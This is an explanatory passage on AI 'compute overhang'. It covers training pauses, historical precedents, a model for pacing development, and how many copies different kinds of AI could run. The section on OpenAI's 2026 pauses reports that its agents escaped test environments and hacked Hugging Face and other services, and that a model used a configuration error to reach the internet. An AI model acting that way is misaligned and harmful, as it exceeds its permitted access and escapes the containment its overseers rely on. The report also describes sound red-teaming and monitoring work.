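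During such a long ban, accumulating chips would make evasion easier. In 2023, 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $1 million, and the essay suggested that this much computation might eventually be enough to train human-level AI. Even if an international ban made chips eleven times more expensive, falling production costs could cancel the increase within about a decade. The essay concluded that a ban lasting several decades would probably require worldwide policing, which might do more harm than the AI. Critics answered that treaties have limited nuclear weapons fairly well without a global police state.

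One critic also thought Belrose was attacking a proposal nobody had made, because supporters of a pause mostly wanted it as a bridge to permanent safety rules and did not expect governments to lift every limit at once. Belrose replied that the necessary international agreement was very unlikely, and that a pause in only some countries would still have the bad effects she described.

Stein-Perlman advised anyone designing a ceiling on training compute to plan what comes after it, such as safety audits of large runs or a ceiling that rises gradually. A rising ceiling spreads the catching up over a longer period but doesn't remove it. Suppose that after a two-year stop the ceiling rises tenfold each year, while the compute available keeps growing fivefold. The permitted runs then take about four years and eight months to catch up. Nobody trains a model 25 times larger than the last one, but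 for more than four years training runs grow tenfold a year, up from fivefold before the pause. Belrose made this objection to gradual release in general. She preferred to compare it with steady progress and no pause, and by that comparison even a careful phase-out means faster growth later.

Unlike limits on training, limits on chips reduce the stock of chips itself. One participant in the LessWrong discussion favoured restricting the most advanced chip factories instead of training runs. If a government delays a large factory by five years, the lost time is harder to make up than lost time on software. Stein-Perlman likewise thought the overhang argument clearly didn't apply to policies that make compute more expensive.

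Such limits would also reduce the number of copies a developer could run. A ceiling on training alone would let that number grow if chip production continues, because a model small enough to be legal could run on more and more chips. A reader of the AI Impacts post made this point with GPT-4, which the reader guessed had taken about 10,000 GPUs to train but could run on eight. Limiting the number of chips used for training, but not the world's total, would widen the gap between the two.

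Researchers can still find better methods under either kind of limit. Another reader thought a ceiling might even help them, because developers who can't get more compute would look harder for ways to use less, and some of those methods might also work at larger scales once the ceiling was gone. Stein-Perlman doubted this, since developers already have good reason to look for such methods.

### Few precedents in other industries

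The argument would be more convincing if other technologies had jumped after a pause. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger looked for examples in several hundred graphs of technological progress, mainly from a database with 135 entries on costs and production and from 21 case studies of sudden improvements. He was looking for a steady trend interrupted by an outside event, followed by rapid growth as engineers used inputs that had kept improving.

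The closest match to an overhang was the land speed record. Progress stalled in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and the record barely improved until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, and after 1958 private buyers could get these engines more easily. A jet-powered car first set the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years. But they didn't quite return to the old trend, and another long gap followed.

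Other cases fit the pattern less well. The capacity of optical cables stalled and then caught up with its old trend, but the delay came from the technology itself, because the next generation needed three new components to work at the same time. Particle accelerators progressed in similar bursts. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods improved. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that producers had suddenly become much more efficient. Supporters of nuclear power do not expect deregulation to restore the cost trend of the 1960s. They hope for plants ten times cheaper, while the old trend would by now have made them about a million times cheaper.

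Heninger concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause, if the pause ended at all. Governments rarely lift restrictions completely. For example, American scientists stopped certain genetic experiments in 1974 and replaced the ban a year later with strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and students, and those students who have chosen another career don't return immediately.

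Readers suggested a possible counterexample in naval history. Treaties limited warships between the world wars while aircraft kept improving. The American carrier fleet then grew about eightfold during the Second World War, counting each small carrier as 30% of a large one. Heninger found the data on fleets too unreliable to settle the matter. The growth probably reflects wartime spending more than an overhang, since the United States would have built many carriers in any war with Japan.

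A reader raised a more serious objection on the blog of AI Impacts, which published the survey. Most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, so when that research stops, progress stops and nothing accumulates. AI may instead be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not developers train frontier models.

Land speed records rose quickly after a pause. Racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so the engines kept improving without them. AI falls somewhere between this case and an industry that makes its own inputs. AI developers buy a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a training pause could slow chip progress, but they would still need chips to run existing models, which would sustain much of the demand. Heninger's survey is good evidence that jumps after a pause are uncommon, but weaker evidence about a pause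 in which most of the market for the key input survives.

### What happened to earlier overhangs in AI

AI has had unused resources before, though not because of a ban. In a 2020 post, Andy Jones expected GPT-3 to prompt Google and other companies to start projects a hundred times larger within months. Nine months later, nobody had announced one. Jones called the post "shrill" and thought a hundredfold increase within 18 months was very unlikely, though a tenfold increase was still possible. Jones still believed that AI projects could use vastly larger budgets, and blamed the delay on how hard it was to convince the people who controlled the money.

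GPT-4 eventually brought most of the predicted increase. By one estimate, training it took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, more than two years after publishing GPT-3, so training compute grew between six and seven times a year, only slightly faster than the fivefold rate assumed earlier. Large amounts of unspent money had not produced a sudden jump, even after GPT-3 showed what bigger models could do.

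The boom after ChatGPT released a much larger overhang. In Second Thoughts, Steve Newman traces the boom to unused chip factories, digital text and computerised office work. He compares it with the spread of the World Wide Web in the 1990s, which was so fast because many people already had computers and modems, and a worldwide telephone network connected them.

The thousandfold growth in computing capacity since the beginning of 2022 is about fivefold a year, so the assumption that training runs grow fivefold a year looks reasonable for the recent past. Companies had to build data centres and factories had to change what they made, so even a huge overhang can take years to use up. A pause could produce a faster jump if the new chips were already installed in data centres and serving customers when it ended. But factories that have already switched to AI chips can't switch again, and Newman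 expects some of these advantages to run out.

### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI has paused some of its most advanced training twice, both times because its models had escaped their test environments. In July 2026, its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs and tests continued. The company restarted the large run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experiments, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

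In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The company had teams of agents try to break out of their environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI fixed the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that the company stopped using its frontier models internally during the pause.

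OpenAI released new models after both restarts, but their timing provides little evidence for or against an overhang. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week after restarting the large run in August, but that run was for future versions and didn't contribute to this model. GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks after the October restart, and OpenAI hasn't said how much of the model's training took place before the pause.

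Any jump after either pause would have been too small to see. If the largest possible training run grows fivefold a year, it grows by about 6% in two weeks and 5% in 11 days. With progress at 15 index points a year, each pause delayed about half a point.

OpenAI's new safeguards may have taken more computing power than that. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. In the earlier examples, running the model takes between a quarter and three quarters of the compute used in reinforcement learning, so monitoring would add about 5 to 15% to the compute needed for a training run. The two restarts therefore fit Heninger's expectation that restrictions outlast a pause, at least when a company imposes the pause on itself.

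They can't show what would happen if every leading developer stopped for two years. OpenAI's rivals kept training, investors had no time to lose interest, and chip makers had no reason to change their plans. OpenAI could also choose when to resume, whereas developers waiting for a legal ban to expire could all start on the same day.

### Using the extra chips for safety

Proposals for longer slowdowns followed. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to pace frontier development, arguing that slower progress could buy a year or two for safety research and testing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, listed four ways to slow down a leading developer. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, summarises them and builds a mathematical model to compare such rules. Each would leave something different in reserve:

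| Proposal | Example | What builds up |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause, with all compute serving customers | No fixed length given | Chips that could return to training |
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research | 70% and 25% | Chips above the 5% left for research on capability |
| Delay before using new models for AI research | Nine months | Stronger models that researchers can't yet use |
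| Limit on the risk of catastrophe | 1% per company per month | Chips, whenever the limit forces a slowdown |

If models improve by 15 index points a year, a developer that ended a nine-month delay all at once would give its researchers models about 11 points better. Under the minimum shares, a developer that had been using half of its compute for capability research would have to cut that compute by nine tenths. If the rule were lifted, the developer could increase it tenfold in a day.

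Gan's own proposal deliberately uses the growth in chips during a pause. The model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at virtually every mental task. Without regulation, this period lasts 18 months, as the AI Futures Project estimates, and the developer's computing power doubles every six months throughout. Research speed rises with the square root of the compute used for capability research, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. More capable AI speeds it up further.

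Suppose a developer pauses capability research for a year at the start of this period, while its computing power quadruples. If half of its original computing power would have gone to that research, an eighth of the new total can do the same amount of work. The developer can then follow its original research path exactly a year late and use the other seven eighths for safety research and customers. Gan calls this *learn-then-replay*. The developer deliberately brings about Stein-Perlman's second model, in which progress resumes at the old rate.

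If the developer instead puts half of its chips back into capability research, it has four times the compute it would have had at the same stage without the pause. In Gan's equations, the period then takes about 11 months instead of 18. The most capable AI arrives five months later than it would have without the pause, so the developer makes up seven of the twelve months. This result falls between Stein-Perlman's two models, a bit closer to full catch-up. It assumes that computing power keeps growing at the same rate during a pause, which the 2023 debate left open.

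Gan also disagrees with Belrose about where the danger comes from. In Gan's model, the risk of moving to a stronger AI depends on how far capability rises, not how fast. Slow progress adds its own risk because people use a dangerous AI for longer. A jump is harmful because it leaves less time to learn how to make later models safer.

Whether the extra time is enough depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In Gan's example, the final AI would be about 57 times more dangerous than the monthly limit allows, so safety research must halve the danger almost six times. With all compute devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The developer has 30 months (the original 18 plus a year of permitted delay), so no plan can meet both the risk limit and the deadline if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed.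 Learn-then-replay can meet both only if productivity is at least about 21% above that minimum.

Gan calculates an 8% chance of catastrophe at the lowest productivity for which the plan works, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two. The example bases these figures on the AI Futures Project's judgements about risk, which it takes as given, so they illustrate how the parts of the problem fit together and are not a forecast.

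The year of permitted delay reflects competition between countries. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A leader that had paused would therefore have to keep most of its new chips out of capability research just as its rival caught up. A regulator would also need to check that the leader was using those chips for safety research, which can be hard to distinguish from capability research when both consist of training and testing the same models.

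## How the effect would differ for other kinds of AI

devrandom's million copies depend on the fact that training today's neural networks takes far more computation than running them. The first AGI might be a different kind of system, and the number of copies that existing chips could run might then be anything from one to hundreds of millions. The size of the effect depends mainly on five questions:

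- How much does it cost to build the system?
- How much computing power does each copy need?
- Can its owner copy it exactly?
- Can existing chips run it?
- What event lets people start using the stock?

A large language model costs a lot to build but little to run. Its copies are identical because they use the same parameter file. Existing AI chips can run them, and developers release the model when training ends.

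### When running is the expensive part

Hand-written programs, unlike neural networks, take far more computation to run than to create. Programmers spend years writing a chess program's rules, but this uses hardly any computation. Playing uses a lot, because the program finds good moves by examining huge numbers of positions. More computing power makes it stronger, so its owner runs it on the biggest machine available. Deep Blue used all its processors for a single game, so it could not run a second copy at the same time.

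With hand-written programs, spare capacity appears only when somebody writes better code. In hippke's experiments, Stockfish 8 matched Kasparov on a processor running at 100 MHz. Deep Blue's 30 general-purpose processors ran at 120 MHz, so each could probably have run a copy of Stockfish at that level. Its chess chips would have sat idle, because they can't run a different program. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, the 2020 post that began the project, hippke guesses that better code will never bring more than a thousandfold gain on a very slow machine. hippke doesn't predict that AGI will be a hand-written program.

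A neural network can be in a similar position if its developer uses less compute to train it and more to run it, so that the first human-level system needs a whole cluster to run. In that case, AI Impacts expects powerful AI to be rare at first.

Suppose 24,000 chips can run only one copy. If the computing power needed to run a copy falls 13-fold a year, the rate at which the price of a fixed level of performance falls, the same chips can run 13 copies after one year, 169 after two, and 145,000 after about 4.6. That last number is the figure for Llama 3 70B after a 90-day training run. If the computing power needed falls only 2.7-fold a year, the rate at which Ho and colleagues found training efficiency improving, reaching 145,000 copies takes 12 years. The slower rate may be more accurate for chips that are already installed, since part of the fall in prices comes from newer chips. At either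 rate, people would see the number of copies rise for years, unless the first few copies were good enough at AI research to speed up the increase.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, cites a forecast that falls between these extremes. The median forecast of 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that, five years after human-level AGI is first demonstrated, running one would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. At the speed per chip in devrandom's example, one copy would need about 1,070 H100s, and 24,000 H100s could run 22 copies. Byrnes thinks the forecast is at least 3,000 times too high.

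Today's models have already moved in this direction, with long reasoning and teams of agents working on one task.

### Brain emulation and the last missing piece

Whole brain emulation means scanning a human brain in enough detail to reproduce its function in software. Nobody knows how much detail that takes. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) defines a series of possible levels of detail, such as simulating neurons, synapses or even molecules.

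A brain emulation needs no training run, because the person it copies has already done the learning. A machine just big enough to run the first emulation therefore has no room for another. Shulman and Sandberg made the same assumption about AI in 2010, so their argument fits emulation better than neural networks. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, there will be few copies at first. If the last requirement is a scanner or a discovery in neuroscience, computers will keep improving in the meantime, and the first emulation can have many copies.

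*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) simulates when the requirements for brain emulation might be met. These are a good enough scanner, enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working program, enough computing power, and a project that can pay for it. Sandberg drew the dates and requirements at random from ranges he considered plausible, and repeated this 100,000 times. Computing power arrived last in 56% of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. These shares depend heavily on the data. With an older set of figures on the cost of computing, neuroscience came last in 51% and computing power in only 32%.

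A simpler calculation shows why the order matters. Suppose a project can spend $1 billion on computers, the top of Sandberg's range, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, the rate Belrose used.

| Years between sufficient computing power and the last missing piece | Emulations for $1 billion | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1 billion |
| 10 | 16 | $63 million |
| 25 | 1,000 | $1 million |
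| 50 | 1 million | $950 |

In the top row, computing power arrives last, and one emulation uses up the whole budget. The cost takes another 25 years to fall to $1 million, roughly the level at which Sandberg expects emulations to compete with human workers. In the bottom row, computers are powerful enough 50 years before neuroscientists learn to interpret a scan, so the project can start a million emulations as soon as they can. The gap could be this long even without slow neuroscience if the brain turns out to be simpler than expected, because computers would then have been powerful enough for decades without anyone knowing.

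The most closely clustered half of Sandberg's scenarios have fewer than 1,000 emulations per $1 million when the technology arrives, but the most extreme tenth reach about 10¹⁶. He says it is unclear how plausible those are. At the rate in the table, computing would become about 23 billion times cheaper between 2014 and 2100, so the extreme cases probably also need prices to fall much faster than that. A project with spare computing power could run its emulations faster instead of running more of them, and one with too little could run an emulation at, for example, a tenth of human speed with a tenth of the computing power.

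The order also affects how much warning people get. If computing power is the last piece, researchers will spend years emulating smaller animals before they have enough to emulate a human brain. If neuroscience is the last piece, the breakthrough may follow a long period of little apparent progress. If scanning is the last piece, a few scanned people may become the templates for a large number of emulations. Electricity needs could also keep early emulations rare. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, an emulation uses far more power than a living brain, and in some it uses more than the whole world generated in 2010.

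In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg suggested that if AI is likely to arrive late and suddenly, governments could fund scanning and neuroscience now, so that emulation comes first and while computing power is still scarce. But if the neuroscience then stalled, the project would produce the kind of sudden arrival it was supposed to prevent. *Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading group as the guide to Bostrom's takeoff theory, notes that a later move from emulations to AI should be less explosive, since the emulations would already be numerous and fast.

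If brain emulation is possible, Sandberg's model gives a 50% chance that it arrives before 2064 and a 2.4% chance that it arrives before 2040. He doesn't estimate the probability that it is possible, and he says the model's inputs are largely his own guesses. Current neural networks aren't moving towards emulation in any important way. Language models learn to imitate what people write, but their developers aren't trying to reproduce how anyone's brain works.

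### A small algorithm in a world full of chips

Developers might instead learn how the brain learns, and write a program that works the same way without copying any particular person. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects AGI to come from an algorithm of this kind. He believes that language models will never reach superintelligence and that researchers have yet to find a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". As evidence that this core exists, he points to the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm built from about 100 million repeating units. Its instructions fit in a fairly small genome, and humans have learned farming, science and rocketry with the same brain design.

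In a 2023 post, Byrnes estimated how much computing power this would take. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on perhaps 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If a computer can replace each signal with one operation, it needs at most about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to match the brain. A high-end gaming card of the time, Nvidia's RTX 4090, could do 8.3 × 10¹³. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one of these cards could run a human-level AGI at human speed, after researchers had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient.

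Memory is the weaker part of the estimate. Byrnes first thought an adult brain stores at most about 10 GB of information, which the card could read through 100 times a second. He raised the limit to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. That much information would not fit in the 16 GB of memory he had assumed, but he kept his overall estimate.

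Byrnes also expects training to take little compute. Growing up to be a competent engineer at 20 takes a person about as much brain activity as working as one for 20 years. Training Karnofsky's AI, by contrast, took as much compute as running one copy for about 300 million years. A brain-like system that needed 20 years of experience at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would use about 6 × 10²² FLOP in training, roughly 1/300 of the compute used to train GPT-4. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the fraction would be 1/1,000.

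This means that most of the overhang would come from chips outside the training cluster. Fitting 20 years of experience into two weeks of training takes the computing power of about 520 copies, so the cluster could run only about that many afterwards, compared with 145,000 for Llama 3 70B. But almost any other modern chip could also run a copy. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in 2025. Each H100 is faster than a gaming card, so OpenAI could have run more than a million copies. Byrnes expects the world's chips to be enough for hundreds of millions of copies by the time such an AI arrives.

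Byrnes gives little weight to Altman's argument that building AGI sooner would reduce the overhang, because if one gaming card is enough, the overhang is already enormous. He also thinks tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once they knew the algorithm, so a government that watched only the giant data centres would miss most of those groups.

Byrnes thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. Scientists have published some 100,000 papers on how the brain works, and he thinks developers could rapidly use the details in them once somebody understood the main idea. He calls this a "neuroscience overhang", so the overhang would include ideas as well as chips. He guesses, with little confidence, that all this will happen in 5 to 25 years.

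Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could still be undiscovered despite the billions of dollars going into AI. He admits that profitable inventions rarely go unnoticed for years, but cites wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He also points out that many mathematical proofs look simple only after somebody has found them. These examples support the possibility of a late discovery, but they give no reason to think that one is close.

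Ryan Greenblatt objected in a reply to the post that developers will have a worse version of the algorithm before they have the efficient one, and that the worse version will probably first be useful on a very large cluster. Greenblatt expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on such a cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine early versions with language models, which would make progress smoother.

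Another reader added that evolution builds brains in small steps that must each be useful by themselves, so the brain's algorithm may consist of, say, 20 separate innovations that researchers have to find one at a time. Byrnes answered that AI with only some of them would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would pay attention until the work was nearly finished. He also thought that adding imitation of human text would hinder a brain-like system, much as a person learns badly by repeating sentences without understanding them.

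The overhang depends most on how much compute the first successful system uses. Greenblatt estimates from the Go program AlphaGo Zero that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more compute. If the first human-level system trains on ten H100s, its developer can get 300 times more compute by renting 3,000, which might take days. If it already uses the largest cluster in the world and compute grows fivefold a year, an increase of 30 to 300 times takes two to three and a half years. Byrnes thinks a small start is plausible because researchers run far more experiments on small machines. But large companies would have strong reason to try an approach on their biggest clusters once it worked even slightly, so Greenblatt's scenario of a large start seems more likely.

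Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI and the brain, argued that memory needs would raise the number of GPUs required for training to about 1,000. Byrnes lowered his probabilities a little in response. OpenAI had more than 1,000 times that many GPUs in 2025, so the higher requirement would limit who could train the system but wouldn't remove the overhang. But if each copy also needed 1,000 GPUs to run, all of OpenAI's chips could run only about 1,100 copies.

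Greenblatt thought there was about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built a powerful AI. He gave about a 10% chance to a milder surprise, in which AI suddenly jumps ahead by at least two years of ordinary progress before it can fully automate AI research. Byrnes says most people working on AI safety disagree with him.

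Since then, language models have given some reason to doubt Byrnes's main premise. He argued that their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which limits them to roughly what humans already know. If the proofs that OpenAI published from its unreleased mathematics model are correct, models have already passed that limit in mathematics. They are also becoming slightly more like the system he describes, because reinforcement learning lets them practise on their own attempts and training a model to a given level of ability takes less compute every year, though they still use vastly more data than a person does.

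### Copies that go on learning

Byrnes expects brain-like AI to keep learning while it works, and developers might give neural networks the same ability. There would then be no finished model, and initially identical copies would diverge as they gained experience.

An AI whose copies each changed their own parameters would need more hardware per copy. Today's copies on a server share one set of parameters, which takes up 140 GB for Llama 3 70B. If each copy needed a separate set, a server with 640 GB of memory could hold four copies instead of 400 with short texts. The chips could also no longer fetch a parameter once and use it for many copies. Keeping one shared set and storing only each copy's changes would avoid most of these problems. If each copy's changes amounted to 1% of the parameters, the server could hold about 190 copies.

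Learning also takes computation. By the 2N and 6N rules, a copy that writes a token and then learns from it uses four times as much compute as one that only writes, so the cluster that could run 145,000 ordinary copies could run about 36,000 that learned from everything they wrote.

In return, the copies could share what they learned. *Foom & Doom 1* lists merging the updates of many clones as one advantage AI could have over people. If 36,000 copies each worked for a day and merged their updates without loss, every copy would gain about a century of experience. Merging is harder than copying a file, though, because two copies may have changed the same parameter in opposite directions. Without merging, the owner has to choose between thousands of specialists and many clones of the best one.

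An AI that learns continually could be fairly weak when its developer first deploys it and become much stronger over the following months on the same chips, so no single event would release the overhang. Safety tests at release would reveal less because, as Byrnes notes, an AI that fails to understand something during a test may work it out later. Delaying the release would also leave the AI with less experience to learn from, so the release gap might grow more slowly than it does for today's models.

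Neither Byrnes nor his critics gave a probability for this change by itself. One reader expected memory and continual learning to work badly at first and improve gradually, which would spread the effect over time. Today's models keep temporary notes and caches, and developers update the models through post-training every few months, so learning still happens mostly in batches and in one place.

### Chips that nobody has made yet

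All of these estimates assume that the new AI can run on chips people already own. If it needs a new kind of chip, there may be no stock to divert. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke points out that the overhang would then stay small until factories had made enough of the new chips, since the many old ones would be useless. Some tasks can't run on old hardware even with the best algorithm, such as driving a car with a games console from the 1970s.

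Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's layout, are the usual example. A GPU keeps its memory apart from its calculating circuits, so fetching data can take longer than the arithmetic. A neuromorphic chip spreads its memory among those circuits, so it can fetch data about as fast as it uses it. Byrnes's post quotes Cannell's view that neuromorphic chips will be the next phase of computing, but Cannell gives no probability that AGI will depend on them.

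If the AI needed such a chip and each chip ran one copy, the number of copies could grow only as fast as factories made chips. A factory that made 10,000 a year would allow 10,000 copies after a year and 50,000 after five. Governments could count the copies by counting the chips. Copying might also be harder, because the brain stores what it learns by changing its own wiring. If a chip did the same, those changes would have to be read out before they could be transferred to another chip.

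A system that runs better on special chips but can also run on GPUs would still have an overhang. If GPUs were a hundredth as efficient, so that each copy needed 100 of them, OpenAI's 1.1 million GPUs could run 11,000 copies before the first new chip factory opened. Byrnes also argues that parts of the brain exist only to make up for biology's weaknesses. He thinks the cerebellum mostly compensates for how slowly neurons send signals. A computer might not need an equivalent, which weakens the case for imitating the brain's hardware.

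Neural networks have already moved partly towards special hardware. The largest models need recent chips with fast memory and connections. But companies have bought millions of these chips to run existing models, and a new model of the same kind can run on them immediately.

### The kinds compared

The last column shows how many copies could run soon after the first human-level system appears, based on the estimates above.

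| Kind of AI | Cost to build | Cost to run a copy | Exact copies? | Runs on existing chips? | Release | Copies at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's large neural networks | Very high | Low | Yes | Yes, if recent | Training ends | Thousands to millions |
| Hand-written programs and search | Much labour, little compute | High | Yes | Yes | Somebody writes better code | One or a few |
| Networks that work mainly while running | Lower than today's | Very high | Yes | Yes, in large clusters | Running costs fall over years | One to a few dozen |
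| Brain emulation | Scanning and research, little compute | High if early, low if late | At first, then they diverge | Probably | The last missing piece arrives | One to a million or more |
| Compact brain-like algorithm | Low | Very low | At first, then they diverge | Yes, even gaming cards | Somebody finds the algorithm | Hundreds on the training cluster, up to hundreds of millions worldwide |
| Networks that keep learning | High | Higher than today's | At first, then they diverge unless merged | Yes | No single event | Fewer than today's, by a factor of 4 to 100 |
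| Systems that need special chips | Unknown | Low on the right chip | Perhaps not | No | Factories make the chips | As many as the new chips can run |
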